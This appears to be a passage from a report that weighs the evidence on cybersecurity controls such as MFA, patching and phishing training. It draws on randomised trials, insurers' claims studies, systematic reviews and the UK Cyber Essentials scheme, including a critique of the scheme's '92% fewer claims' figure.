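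The best evidence for confounding is Marsh McLennan's finding that firms with MFA for administrators had more incidents than firms without it. This could be chance, but if large firms have more incidents and are also more likely to use MFA, the comparison would hide part of its benefit. Insurers could learn more by recording whether the account an intruder used had MFA, and which kind, then comparing those accounts with similar ones at clients that had no claim.

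## Experiments and before-and-after studies

Insurers know which clients had a control and which filed claims, but they can't observe how the same clients would have fared without it. Random assignment is the best substitute for that observation. If a lottery decides who gets a control, both groups will have about the same mix of well-run and badly run firms, even if nobody has measured how well they are run. In the earlier hypothetical example, a useless control appeared to halve claims because well-run firms had mostly chosen it. If a lottery had divided the same 8,000 firms, each group would have contained about 2,000 well-run and 2,000 badly run firms and filed about 60 claims, so the control would have shown no effect.

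### Why trials are rare

Serious losses are too rare for small trials to show whether a control reduces them. At Coalition's claim rate of 1.54% a year, a one-year trial of a control that prevents 30% of claims would need about 9,500 firms in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. For ransomware claims alone, at 0.32% a year, the trial would need about 46,000 firms in each group. Firms would also have to accept random assignment, which would leave half of them without the control.

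Compliance rules can also restrict experiments. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) describes a trial among 14,051 employees of an American financial technology firm. The researchers could withhold training from only 529 people because the firm had to train most of its staff every year.

Researchers who study phishing training can avoid the sample-size problem by randomising employees instead of firms and counting clicks on fake phishing emails, since clicks are far more common than insurance claims. But these experiments don't measure losses.

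### Three trials of phishing training

Many employers send their staff fake phishing emails and show anyone who clicks a page that explains the mistake, a practice called embedded training. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested it on 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, who each received one fake email a month for eight months in 2023. The study randomly assigned the employees to five groups. In the control group, anyone who clicked saw an error page. In the other four, anyone who clicked saw a lesson that was either generic or tailored to the email, and either static or interactive.

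*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reports a similar trial at a company with more than 56,000 employees. Over 15 months, 14,733 of them received eight fake emails each, and half would see a training page if they fell for one. Rozema and Davis instead tested training that employees completed beforehand, either videos alone or videos with interactive exercises. Each employee then received a single fake email.

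| Organisation | Employees | Click rate, control group | Click rate, training groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| UC San Diego Health (average over ten emails) | 19,789 | 13.8% | 12.0% |
| Large company | 14,733 | 5.2% | 6.1% |
| Financial technology firm | 12,511 | 9.8% | 10.5% |

The difference at UC San Diego Health is 1.7 percentage points before rounding. After adjusting for the email, the month and earlier failures, Ho and colleagues estimated that training reduced the odds of clicking by 9.5%, with a 95% interval from 5% to 14%. The effect is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small compared with the differences between emails. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a fake notice about their Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about a change to the vacation policy.

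At the large company, the training group clicked 16% more often than the control group and took 27% more dangerous actions, such as entering a password. Lain and colleagues suggest the page gave people a false sense of security. In a survey afterwards, 43% of those who remembered the page said seeing it had made them feel safe. Only 151 people completed the survey, so this explanation is a guess, but the increase was statistically clear.

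The third trial's results are less conclusive than its title suggests. With only 462 people left in the control group, the 95% interval for the effect of training runs from a click rate about 2 percentage points lower to one 3.5 points higher. The trial therefore can't rule out a benefit as large as the one at UC San Diego Health. A poster from Purdue University, *Does Phishing Training Work?*, seems to describe an earlier portion of the same trial, with about 4,000 employees. According to the poster, interactive training increased the reporting of suspicious emails by 37%. In the full trial, the reporting rate was 9.9% with interactive training and 8.9% without training, a relative increase of 11% that could easily be due to chance.

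Embedded training reaches only people who click. At UC San Diego Health, about 10% of employees had clicked after one month and 56% after eight. If that share rose steadily, about 30% of employees in the training groups would have seen a lesson by the time a typical later email arrived. If the whole benefit came from those people, the lesson would have lowered their click rate by roughly six points. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed 24% of them. The trial is therefore a good test of embedded training as employers run it, but a weaker test of whether anyone can learn to spot phishing.

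People who completed an interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking later than people who saw one without finishing it. But finishing wasn't assigned at random, so the finishers may have been more careful to begin with. Ho and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because people who finished a static lesson showed no such benefit. However, finishing an interactive lesson is probably a better sign of a careful employee, because it required answering every question, while finishing a static one took little more than a click at the bottom of the page.

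The company trial also tested a technical measure, with much better results. A second lottery determined whether the fake emails carried a warning that they looked suspicious. Employees clicked 3,964 times without a warning, 1,427 times with a short one and 1,289 times with a detailed one, a reduction of about two-thirds. The benefit would probably be smaller in normal use. The company put these warnings only on its own fake emails, so employees could learn that a warning always meant phishing, whereas a real filter misses some attacks and flags some legitimate messages.

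### What the same records suggest without a control group

Most employers that run phishing exercises have no control group, and their records can make training look either harmful or very effective.

Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, studied 19,341 university employees over 17 campaigns. Those who clicked on one fake email had a 20% chance of clicking on the next, compared with 9% for those who had not. After adjusting for earlier behaviour and lasting differences between people, the researchers estimated that a click and the training page that followed raised the chance of clicking on the next email by between 1.4 and 7.1 percentage points, less than the raw difference of 11. They attribute most repeat clicking to differences between people. Everyone who clicked saw a training page, so even the adjusted estimates cannot separate the effect of the training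 from that of the click.

*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite. The study followed more than 1,300 employees at 20 subsidiaries of a European holding company, where anyone who failed a test had to complete a short course before resuming work. The failure rate fell from 8.5% in January 2024 to an average of 4.2% in the last quarter of the year. Compulsory courses may well work better than the optional pages in the company trial, but this study can't show it, because the test emails changed from month to month. The share of recipients fooled ranged from zero to 36% depending on the template, so an easier mix of emails at the end of the year could have produced much of the fall.

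Tóth and colleagues also say that feedback made people 70% less likely to repeat a mistake, because about 70% of those who failed once did not fail again. That doesn't follow. Each email fooled about 5% of recipients, and employees received about ten. If everyone had the same 5.1% chance of failing each time and nobody learned anything, 78% of those who failed at least once would have failed exactly once:

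10 × 0.051 × 0.949⁹ / (1 − 0.949¹⁰) ≈ 0.78

### Why firms that run exercises may still have fewer incidents

In Marsh McLennan's questionnaire study, firms that ran phishing exercises had 43% fewer incidents than firms that did not. Ho and colleagues cite a Korean study of 7,089 organisations, which similarly found that those spending more time on security training had fewer incidents. The trials make it hard to believe that better-trained employees account for a difference as large as 43%.

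As with stolen logins, an attacker usually needs only one success. If a phishing campaign reaches 100 people who each have a 2% chance of clicking, it gets at least one click 87% of the time. If training lowers each person's chance by an eighth, as it did at UC San Diego Health, the campaign still gets at least one click 83% of the time. Training also can't prevent the many incidents that begin without a phishing email.

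Confounding is the most likely explanation for most of the 43%. As with hardening, the few firms without the control (11%) probably also lacked other basic measures.

But the company and hospital trials measured what a lesson adds to an existing programme, while the questionnaire compared firms that had a programme with firms that had none. Everyone in both trials received fake emails, including the control groups, and UC San Diego Health also gave all its staff an annual security course. Receiving fake emails might make people more cautious even without a lesson, and neither trial would detect that effect.

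Exercises may also help a firm respond. In the company trial, employees had a button for reporting suspicious emails, and about 10% of the reports on fake emails arrived within five minutes. During the last five months, their reports of real phishing led to the discovery of 252 campaigns comprising 28,830 emails. A firm that removes the remaining copies of an email after the first report could avoid an incident even if its employees click as often as employees elsewhere. However, Rozema and Davis found no significant effect of training on reporting, so there is little evidence that training itself increases it.

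### Tracking firms before and after they buy insurance

When a lottery is impossible, researchers can follow the same firms over time and use other firms to estimate what would have happened anyway. This is an event study. Marsh and the University of St. Gallen conducted the one mentioned earlier, which found no evidence that buying cyber insurance attracts ransomware. They drew on more than ten years of records for clients with revenue below $1 billion, set the year of purchase as year zero for each buyer, and compared buyers with clients that never bought cover. In its simplest form, the calculation is

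effect = (buyers' rate after − buyers' rate before) − (non-buyers' rate after − non-buyers' rate before)

If ransomware hit 1.0% of insurance buyers per year before they bought and 1.6% per year afterwards, while the yearly rate for non-buyers rose from 1.0% to 1.5%, the estimated effect of buying insurance would be an increase of 0.1 percentage points. This method removes the effect of lasting differences between the groups and of any general rise in ransomware. It relies on the assumption that both groups' rates would have changed by the same amount if nobody had bought insurance.

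To support this assumption, Marsh shows that buyers and non-buyers had similar ransomware rates before the buyers took out insurance. But Marsh had grouped firms by their earlier risk trends, so the similarity is partly a result of the selection. Similar earlier rates also don't rule out a change at the time of purchase. Insurers often require controls such as MFA before they offer cover. If insurance attracted some attacks and the new controls stopped about as many, the rate would stay flat. The study therefore shows what a firm can expect after buying insurance, but not whether criminals look for insured victims.

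Marsh also had to assume that each client used only one broker. If some apparent non-buyers had bought cyber cover through another broker, the comparison group would have included insured firms, and any effect of insurance would have looked smaller than it was. On the other hand, firms without cyber insurance have less reason to tell their broker about an attack, so recorded attacks should rise after a purchase even if real ones don't. Marsh reduced this problem by including incidents reported under every type of insurance, and it found no such increase anyway.

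The title of Marsh's study says that buying insurance "Doesn't Change Your Risk of an Attack", which is a stronger claim than that the study found no evidence of an increase. Marsh does not state how many firms it studied or give its estimates as numbers, so readers can't tell how large an increase the study could have missed.

### An event study of managed detection and response

The same design could test a control such as MDR. An insurer would record when each client adopted it, find similar clients that had not yet done so, and compare how claims in the two groups changed from the years before adoption to the years after. Suppose the claim rate fell from 3.0% to 1.5% among 2,000 adopters and from 2.5% to 2.0% among 2,000 similar firms. The estimated effect would be a reduction of 1.0 percentage point, but the 95% interval would run from a reduction of 2.3 points to an increase of 0.3,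 so the insurer would need more firms or more years of data to tell whether MDR reduced claims.

A bigger threat is regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually bad result to be followed by a more ordinary one. Suppose that 1,000 firms each face a constant 2% risk of a claim per year. In the first year, 20 of them have a claim, and all 20 buy MDR. Even if MDR does nothing, those firms together will file an average of 0.4 claims the next year, an apparent reduction of 98%. Subtracting the trend among other firms would barely change this. If this is happening, the insurer should see a jump in claims just before firms adopt MDR.

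One remedy is to study firms whose own losses didn't determine when they adopted MDR. If an insurer began to require MDR at every renewal from 1 January, clients that renew in January would have to adopt it almost a year before clients that renew in December. A firm's renewal month probably has little to do with how well it is run or how recently it was attacked, so comparing the two groups during that year would be almost like comparing groups chosen at random.

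Insurers could test some measures with randomized experiments at little cost. At-Bay's warnings seem to speed up patching, but firms that buy cyber insurance may be quicker to patch anyway. At-Bay could email every client with an unpatched device and also phone a randomly chosen half of them, then use later scans to see who had installed the fix. If 50% of clients normally patched within a month and the call raised this to 60%, a trial with about 385 firms in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Every client would still get a warning, but the trial would measure patching rather than losses.

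### Laboratory attacks and small field studies

Researchers can also build a network and invite people to attack it. Erola, Axon and colleagues (2021) did this in *Control effectiveness* with a capture-the-flag study, in which participants try to break into a test system and retrieve planted data. The organisers can add or remove a control while keeping everything else the same, which no insurer can do with its clients.

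Such exercises are better at showing whether a control blocks a technique than how much it reduces losses. Volunteers with a few hours may give up where a ransomware group would try again the next week. With few participants, one very skilled team can decide the result. Test networks also tend to lack the forgotten accounts, exemptions and unread alerts that help intruders in real ones.

Asking practitioners is easier, but their answers do little to rank controls. Axon, Erola and colleagues (2021), in *Practitioners’ Views on Cybersecurity Control Adoption and Effectiveness*, surveyed 30 security professionals about 20 widely recommended controls. A majority rated every control effective or very effective. When asked to name up to three of the most effective, respondents most often chose vulnerability assessment and control of administrator privileges, but only seven people chose each. Respondents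 also tended to rate a control slightly higher if they thought few organisations used it. Axon and colleagues suggest that practitioners may expect more of controls whose failings they have not yet experienced.

Small field studies use real organisations, but too few of them. *Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity* (Corona-Fraga, Díaz-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that combines an organisation's own security data with outside information about threats, scores how likely an attack is, and recommends controls. The paper reports that, across 15 organisations, adopting the method was associated with fewer incidents and faster detection and response. It calls this preliminary support, which is fair because one or two organisations could account for the difference in so small a group. Regression to the mean could also explain some of the improvement, because an organisation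 is most likely to take on a project like this after a bad year.

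## What reviews of all the studies conclude, and how strong the evidence is

Weak studies can support a firm conclusion if they have different weaknesses and still agree. Two reviews differ on whether studies of security controls agree enough to rank the controls. Woods and Böhme (2021), in *SoK*, asked which interventions reduce harm and judged that an answer was "unavailable based on current evidence". Three years later, Woods and Sezaneh Seymour published a ranking.

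### Why the 2021 review gave no ranking

Woods and Böhme treat a firm's breaches as the result of the threat it faces, its exposure and its security. Researchers can't measure these directly, so they rely on indicators, such as the number of internet-facing machines for exposure or the speed of patching for security. Studies that ignore threat and exposure can produce absurd results, such as that firms that spend more on security or apply updates suffer more compromises.

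Suppose that fast patching lowers the yearly risk of a compromise from 15% to 10% at highly exposed firms and from 2% to 1% at other firms. If 80% of the fast patchers are highly exposed, compared with 20% of the slow ones, then 8.2% of the fast patchers suffer a compromise each year and 4.6% of the slow ones do. Fast patching helps both kinds of firm but looks harmful when they are counted together.

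Woods and Böhme found that security was important in explaining rates of compromise in studies that accounted for threat and exposure, especially when researchers combined several indicators. This is good evidence that security matters, but a combined score can't show which control to adopt first.

### How the 2024 review produced one

In *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?*, Woods and Seymour give three reasons why they could reach an answer. They included industry reports with data on claims and losses, while the earlier review relied on academic studies of the few incidents that become public. They looked for rankings that recurred across studies instead of expecting any one study to settle the question. They also had three more years of research.

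They also answered an easier question than Woods and Böhme, who had asked what reduces harm. A recurring ranking shows only which controls best predict fewer incidents. Some of the studies behind the ranking, including Marsh McLennan's questionnaire study, didn't adjust for threat or exposure.

Woods and Seymour's review included only studies from 2017 onwards that used data from real systems facing real attackers, tested the effect of controls, procedures or technologies, and measured an outcome that matters to the whole organisation. The requirement for real attackers excluded Such and colleagues' 2019 study of the Cyber Essentials scheme. They drew 200 known flaws at random and worked out how these would affect four imaginary companies. The scheme's controls at least partly dealt with 98.5% of the 137 flaws that could have affected the companies. But the study assumed that firms patch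 on time, and real attackers don't pick flaws at random.

Eighteen studies qualified, eleven from industry and seven from academia. Woods and Seymour looked for academic studies through earlier systematic reviews, but looked for security vendors' studies through opportunistic searches and by asking a handful of practitioners. They applied the requirement about outcomes loosely, accepting several academic studies that counted infected devices and the Microsoft and Google studies, which measured accounts rather than organisations.

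The 18 studies yielded 128 variables, each with a number describing its link to incidents or costs. Because the studies measured different things in different ways, Woods and Seymour compared how controls ranked within each study, not the sizes of the effects. But a control's rank depends on what else the study tested. If patching reduces claims by 20%, it will rank first in a study where every other control achieves 10% and last in one where they all achieve 25%. Rank also depends on which outcome the study measured. IBM's 2023 study of breach costs ranked secure software development first among 26 factors, staff training second and response planning third. In Marsh McLennan's study of how often incidents happen, phishing exercises ranked sixth.

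### What came out on top

Woods and Seymour rank attack surface management first, which in their review includes hardening, and patch cadence second. They don't rank the rest. They found that MFA, monitoring, identity management (including PAM) and cloud email were also associated with fewer incidents, while certain makes of VPN were associated with more. They found little evidence for particular security products. They also concluded that how a firm implements a control seems to matter more than whether it has one, which is part of their case against mandating specific controls.

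Woods and Seymour describe the top two places as consistent across studies, which is too strong. In Marsh McLennan's questionnaire study, a seven-day target for fixing high-severity flaws tied for fourth place, behind PAM and EDR. Some of the evidence on attack surface is also about size, such as the finding that the size of web hosts largely explained how much abuse they had. Woods and Seymour call this part of the attack surface irreducible, since a firm can shrink it only by doing less business. Their evidence on the part a firm can reduce comes mainly from studies of open ports and infected machines, and from Marsh McLennan's hardening result, where only 4% of firms lacked the control. The evidence that a large attack surface predicts incidents is therefore stronger than the evidence that shrinking it prevents them.

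Patching has support from more sources, but they aren't all independent. Marsh McLennan worked on three of the studies that found a link (its own, one with Bitsight and one with SecurityScorecard), so the same insurance claims may appear in more than one. Gallagher Re and Coalition provide separate support.

### How much the admitted weaknesses matter

Woods and Seymour acknowledge that the studies define controls differently. Their top-ranked category, attack surface, combines open ports, peer-to-peer file sharing and tools that enforce settings, so a regulator can't tell which of these accounts for the ranking. Patching is defined more consistently, although some studies measured firms' targets and others measured their practice. Even a clearly defined control varies from firm to firm. In *What Cyber Insurance Claims Reveal About Real Cyber Risk*, an interview summary by the threat intelligence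 company Team Cymru, Woods contrasts controls with injections, which give every patient the same dose.

The shortage of causal evidence is more serious. None of the 18 studies was a randomised trial of a control's effect on losses, and few tried to establish cause at all. Gandal and colleagues did try, using a survey of Israeli firms. Before they corrected for timing, each additional control, out of 20, was associated with a 2.3 percentage point *higher* probability of an incident. After they used firms' response to a government directive to make the correction, each additional control was associated with a 4.7-point lower probability, with a 95% interval from a 10.2-point reduction to a 0.8-point increase. Since a correction can reverse the direction of an estimated effect, it could easily change how controls rank against each other.

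Woods and Seymour reply that correlations are a reliable guide when technical understanding supports them. This strengthens the case for patching, because a patch closes a hole that an attacker could use. But there are good technical reasons to expect nearly every control on the list to work, including MFA for administrators, which showed no benefit in Marsh McLennan's data. We therefore can't use technical understanding to determine whether patching should rank above PAM.

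The bias towards what scans can detect mostly leaves gaps lower down. Only two studies covered identity management, and the review has no separate result for MDR. On backups, it cites Arete's cases, in which having backups made no statistical difference to whether victims paid a ransom. Woods and Seymour point out that scanners detect what attackers can see, which is true of an attacker looking for a vulnerable VPN, but an intruder with a stolen password doesn't need a flaw that a scan could find.

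They also accept that attackers change, but note that patching and attack surface management have been around for decades. The standard for doing them well can still change, however. Marsh McLennan tested seven-day patching targets with incidents from 2020 and 2021. According to one of Team Cymru's two summaries of Woods's remarks, attackers exploit flaws within 24 to 48 hours of disclosure, which would make a seven-day target too slow. The other summary gives weeks or a month, in which case seven days would be adequate. Risk & Insurance reports that the share of firms with such a target for critical flaws rose from 53% to 89% between Marsh McLennan's two studies. Having a target therefore reveals less about a firm than it used to.

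### Commercial interests

Seymour worked at Coalition, and Woods was affiliated with both Coalition and the University of Edinburgh. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* lists these affiliations but declares no conflict of interest, although Coalition's 2023 claims report is one of the 18 studies. Removing that report would not change the top two places, but the advice on cloud email would then depend on At-Bay and the advice on VPN makers on Bitsight. Bitsight found that firms running Pulse Secure software were 2.6 times as likely to suffer ransomware.

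Removing Marsh McLennan's questionnaire study would weaken the review's evidence far more. The review would lose its largest result for hardening and its only separate estimates of how MFA, monitoring and PAM each affect how often whole organisations have incidents.

Woods and Seymour also concede that industry studies lack conventional peer review, often omit details of their methods and seldom report that a company's own product failed. In the studies' defence, they observe that the findings favour work that is hard to sell, such as patching and hardening systems, which a firm's own staff can do by following free guidance. They compare this to healthcare companies recommending fresh air and exercise.

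This is a reasonable answer to the suspicion that vendors shaped the results to sell a particular product. Marsh McLennan's highest ratio, for example, came from a question that named a standard Windows feature. But several of the companies, including Bitsight and SecurityScorecard, sell help with this work. In a contribution to Pain and Romanosky's report for the Geneva Association, an insurance industry body, Seymour and Woods themselves describe how Coalition alerts clients to new flaws and runs a support centre that helps fix them. A finding that exposed devices and missing fixes matter most is good publicity for such services. The finding may still be correct, but some of the companies behind it stand to gain more from it than the comparison with fresh air suggests.

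### Reviews from 2025 and 2026

Hardening again ranked first in Marsh McLennan's 2025 update, but neither patching nor PAM was in the top five, which makes patching's earlier second place less certain. The spread of patching targets may partly explain patching's drop.

The Atlantic Council cites Woods and Seymour's review as an early effort and concludes that nobody yet knows which practices are best. It warns that measures that look effective can have poor results, such as complex passwords and frequent resets, which the American standards institute NIST used to recommend. The Israeli survey gave both as examples of a strong password policy, one of its six basic controls, so firms could get credit for a practice that NIST had dropped.

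Pain and Romanosky's report adds little independent evidence about particular controls. It cites Marsh McLennan's result on response exercises as evidence that common controls work, and repeats an estimate by the Identity Theft Resource Center, an American non-profit, that simple measures such as MFA could have prevented more than 94% of data breaches in 2024. The footnote covers only six breaches, each with at least 100 million victims, and according to it MFA could have prevented four of them. The 94% may therefore be a share of the people affected, not of the breaches.

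Dingchen Ning of the University of St. Gallen suggests that outside security scores may predict incidents better than questionnaires do, which would strengthen the scan-based case for patching. But he also notes that scores are sometimes adjusted after an incident. A study that used adjusted scores would find a closer link with breaches than the original scores had.

A list from Indiana University's Center for Applied Cybersecurity Research (CACR) conflicts more directly with the ranking. CACR's *Applying a Practical, Evidence-Based Approach to Cybersecurity Controls* scores safeguards by how many of three sources support them: a model from the Center for Internet Security, Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report* and the Australian government's Essential Eight. The top twelve safeguards include three forms of MFA, an isolated backup and updates to anti-malware signatures, but not general software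 patching. The scores measure agreement between sources, not the size of each safeguard's effect, so they aren't a good reason to move MFA above patching. *A systematic review of voluntary cybersecurity standards* (2025) doesn't settle the order either, because it ranks measures by how much researchers have studied them.

### Grades for nine controls

The table below gives effects as percentage reductions where possible. Most of the figures could be confounded. Independence is high where the researchers had no related product or insurance to sell.

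Training has the best evidence and some of the weakest results. It isn't necessarily the worst control, because nobody has tested the others in comparable trials, where their effects might also look smaller. The trials also tested a narrow kind of training. According to Team Cymru, Woods found that lessons on more advanced tricks, such as persuading staff to install remote management software, appear to have reduced claims, though it isn't clear what counts as advanced.

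| Control | Direction of effect | Range of sizes | Best design available | Independence of source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MFA | Protects accounts; unclear for whole firms | Accounts: 76% to over 99% of attacks stopped. Firms: 19% more to 31% fewer incidents | Login records of attackers with the correct password | Low: Microsoft and Google studied their own products |
| EDR | Fewer incidents | 34% to 55% fewer | Questionnaires matched with claims | Medium: one insurance broker |
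| MDR | Probably less damage | No direct estimate; 36% fewer incidents with a well-equipped, round-the-clock monitoring centre | Claim files without a full comparison group | Low: At-Bay sells MDR |
| Backups | Fewer ransom payments if the data are recoverable | No benefit from merely having backups; payment about 80% less common with full recovery than with none | Police and incident response files, with statistical adjustment | High: academic researchers |
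| Patching | Fewer incidents | 25% to 54% fewer | Scans matched with later claims | Mixed: brokers, an insurer and companies that sell security scores |
| Hardening | Fewer incidents | 82% fewer with enforced settings; 50% to 85% fewer claims without certain exposed VPNs | Scans matched with claims, plus a sudden campaign against one device maker | Mixed: a broker and insurers, with some academic support |
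| PAM | Fewer incidents | 66% fewer | Questionnaires matched with claims | Medium: one insurance broker |
| Training | Little or no effect on clicks; fewer incidents in a raw comparison | Clicks: 16% more to 12% fewer. Incidents: 43% fewer | Randomised trials, for clicks only | High for the trials |
| Response planning | Slightly fewer incidents; effect on cost uncertain | 13% fewer with regular exercises | Questionnaires matched with claims | Medium: one insurance broker |

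## What happens when controls are made compulsory

Legislators cannot infer what a law requiring a control would achieve from the control's effect in that table, even if that effect is well supported. Firms that choose a control usually want it to work, but a firm that installs it to satisfy a regulator may do only the minimum the law requires. A law also changes nothing at firms that already have the control or ignore the law.

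Suppose a control cuts a firm's yearly risk of a claim from 2% to 1%, and 60% of firms already have it. The overall claim rate is then 1.4%. After a new law requires the control, three-quarters of the remaining firms buy it, but half of those buyers never configure it properly and get no benefit. Only 15% of all firms become safer, and the overall rate falls to 1.25%. The law therefore prevents about 11% of claims, even though the control halves the risk at firms where it works.

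### The argument against mandating particular controls

Woods and Seymour emphasize how controls are implemented, and so conclude in *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* that rules mandating specific controls are unlikely to reduce risk. For example, one firm might require MFA only for network administrators and let their sessions last indefinitely, while another might require it of everyone and make them log in again every day. Both firms would satisfy a rule that only required them to use MFA.

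Woods and Seymour add that regulators lack the figures they would need to choose between security products. During the Covid pandemic, governments could compare a vaccine that reduced risk by 97% with one that reduced it by 91%. Woods and Seymour rarely found estimates that would let regulators compare even whole classes of security product.

The review's conclusion about mandates is a prediction, because the studies it covered were of controls, not laws. Implementation matters, but a badly implemented control can still be useful. In the earlier example of an organisation with 500 accounts, MFA with ten risky exemptions still cut expected compromises by 79%. A mediocre roll-out could therefore be a large improvement for a firm that starts with no MFA.

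Woods and Seymour would still accept mandates that push firms towards good processes and outcomes, such as fast patching and a small attack surface, although they admit that nobody knows the best way to achieve these. Such rules are harder to evade than a list of required products, but harder to enforce. An inspector can check in an afternoon whether a firm's remote logins require MFA, but needs months of records to judge how quickly it patches.

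### The case for a minimum standard

A firm deciding how much to spend on security has little reason to count the losses of people whose data it holds, because it bears little of that cost itself. *Summary of research on the economic impact of cyber attacks* (2025), published by Britain's technology ministry, DSIT, includes an estimate by the consultancy Frontier Economics that data breaches in 2023 led to fraud against 437,000 people in the UK, at a cost of about £755 million a year. The estimate is rough because it takes the extra risk of fraud after a breach from an Australian study, and because people who do more online may be more exposed to both breaches and fraud.

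Suppose a control costs a firm £10,000 a year, saves it £6,000 in expected losses and saves its customers another £8,000. The firm has no financial reason to buy the control, even though the total benefit exceeds the cost. A mandate or a large enough fine for breaches would correct this. The fine would leave the firm free to choose its own controls, but it comes after the harm, and a small firm may be unable to pay it.

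A minimum standard could also reach firms that would otherwise do nothing. Cyber Essentials is voluntary for most organisations, and after almost ten years just over 31,000 of more than 5 million eligible organisations held a certificate, according to The Record's *Trickle-down cyber economics*. Many others have the controls without the certificate, and in a 2023 government survey 20% of businesses said they had all five kinds of control in the scheme. Most businesses still fall below a standard the government regards as basic.

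These arguments support requiring some controls, but they don't show which ones. Cyber Essentials is a useful test because it specifies its controls and the government has published claims about how well they work.

### Cyber Essentials and real attacks

Cyber Essentials covers firewalls, secure configuration, access control, malware protection and security updates. The UK government launched the scheme in 2014 and soon required it for some contracts that involve sensitive or personal information. *A decade of Cyber Essentials*, a post by Anne W of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), traces the scheme to an investigation of attacks on several large organisations. Government analysts judged that at least one of the five controls would have stopped the attacks from progressing.

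The finding by Such and colleagues that the controls dealt with 98.5% of relevant flaws is weaker than it sounds. It includes the 29% of flaws that the controls only partly mitigated, and it measures the share of flaws, not of attacks. Attackers exploit only about 5% of known flaws, so they would perhaps ever have used seven of the 137 relevant flaws in the sample. The study therefore contains very little evidence about the flaws that attackers exploit. Many intruders, like the one at Advanced, also don't need a flaw to get in.

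In *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls*, Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) analysed 45 usable reports of real breaches from a company that manages security for other organisations. For each breach, they drew a tree of the steps that led to the damage and marked where a control could have blocked the attacker.

The five controls were enough to deal with the earliest steps of the initial break-in in 25 of the 45 cases (56%), but they were enough for the whole initial phase in only 17 (38%). The remaining cases also needed measures outside the scheme. Logging and monitoring would have helped in 26 incidents and staff education in 23, and backups were relevant to the nine ransomware cases. Among the scheme's own controls, firewalls and secure configuration each applied to 39 incidents, while security updates applied to only 19.

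The researchers made these judgements with hindsight, which tends to make controls look more effective than they are. They counted education as a barrier in about half of the incidents, but the randomised trials found that phishing lessons barely changed how often people clicked, so a lesson that could have stopped an employee from clicking probably wouldn't have. On the other hand, attacks that basic controls defeat don't produce incident reports, so the controls may stop a larger share of all attacks than they would have stopped of the 45 that succeeded.

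### Where the 92% figure comes from

British ministers and officials often say that organisations with Cyber Essentials make 92% fewer insurance claims. DSIT's footnote for the figure leads to the NCSC's page about the scheme and to *Cyber Essentials management information*, which counts certificates, not insurance claims. Anne W attributes the figure to the provider of the free insurance that comes with certification, but doesn't give the number of claims or policies.

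The government doesn't seem to have those numbers. When asked how many payouts the insurance makes each year, it said it did not hold the information because the insurance is a commercial arrangement, according to Parallel Parliament, a site that republishes parliamentary records. In December 2025 a minister said the government held no data on whether certified organisations had reported incidents, and cited the 92% in the same answer (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

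The policy's terms limit what the 92% figure can measure. *Insurance Cover*, published by CyberSmart, which sells certification, says that the insurer AIG provides up to £25,000 of cover to British organisations that have a turnover below £20 million, certify their whole organisation and opt in. The figure therefore provides no evidence about large companies. *Cyber Liability Insurance*, published by IASME, which runs the scheme, says that the policy also excludes money stolen electronically and cyber fraud. Payment fraud made up 30% of At-Bay's claims, so the figure leaves out one of the most common kinds of loss.

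The comparison group matters even more. An earlier official figure of 80%, based on claims from 2022, came from comparing certified organisations with others that had the same policy but no certificate. If the 92% comes from the same kind of comparison, the certified group received its insurance free with the certificate, while the other group presumably chose to pay for it. Firms that pay for insurance may expect more trouble and are more likely to remember that they have it.

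Differences in how often firms claim could alone make a moderate effect look huge. Suppose that the controls halve the yearly rate of insured incidents from 2% to 1%. Paying customers claim for 80% of their incidents, while firms with free cover claim for only one in eight, because many forget about the policy or find £25,000 too little to bother with. The claim rate is then 1.6% for paying customers and 0.125% for firms with free cover, which is 92% lower. If the insurer also counted certified organisations that never opted in, the difference would be even larger.

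Certified firms are also unusual among businesses small enough to qualify. CyberSmart's *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026) puts uptake at about 52% of large employers, but only 7.4% of small firms and 1.4% of micro firms. An eight-person firm that pays for certification probably has a demanding customer, a good IT supplier or an owner who worries about security, and any of these could reduce its claims even without the certificate.

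The rise from 80% to 92% is suspicious too. It means certified firms' claim rate fell from 20% to 8% of the comparison group's within about two years, although the scheme's basic controls stayed the same. A small number of claims could produce that change. The insurer could resolve much of this doubt by publishing the number of claims and policies for both groups by firm size, and by counting only firms that knew they were covered.

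### A company that required certification

St. James's Place, a British wealth manager, went further than the government and required the more than 2,800 independent firms that sell its services to get Cyber Essentials Plus. Plus has the same technical requirements as the basic certificate, but an outside auditor tests the firm's systems. The company's head of cyber security said in an interview published by IASME that incidents across the network had fallen by about 80% since 2023.

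This is more direct evidence about a mandate than the insurance figure, because the firms did not choose certification, but it lacks a comparison group. While the requirement took effect, St. James's Place also ran training, webinars and regional briefings that described real attacks on its partner firms. These may have reduced incidents or changed which incidents firms reported. If the company introduced the requirement after a bad year, regression to the mean would also explain some of the fall.

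St. James's Place may have the data for a better estimate. It put more than 1,600 firms through certification in six months and the rest at other times. It could compare incidents at newly certified firms with incidents in the same months at firms still waiting, which would remove the effects of company-wide training and changes in the threat. Eager firms probably certified first, so the company would also need to check that both groups had similar incident records beforehand.

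The company chose Plus because it wanted proof that every firm had implemented the controls correctly. It says the basic certificate, which relies on self-assessment, would have given it far less assurance.

### Compliance on paper in American hospitals

From 2011, American hospitals could receive federal money for using electronic health records if they attested that they met certain standards, which included assessing security risks. Kwon and Johnson (2018), in *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, matched hospitals that had attested with similar ones that had not, then compared how their data breaches changed. Hospitals that attested had fewer breaches by outsiders at first, but no further improvement the following year. Accidental breaches by staff rose at first and later fell. Kwon and Johnson found no link between attestation and deliberate breaches by insiders.

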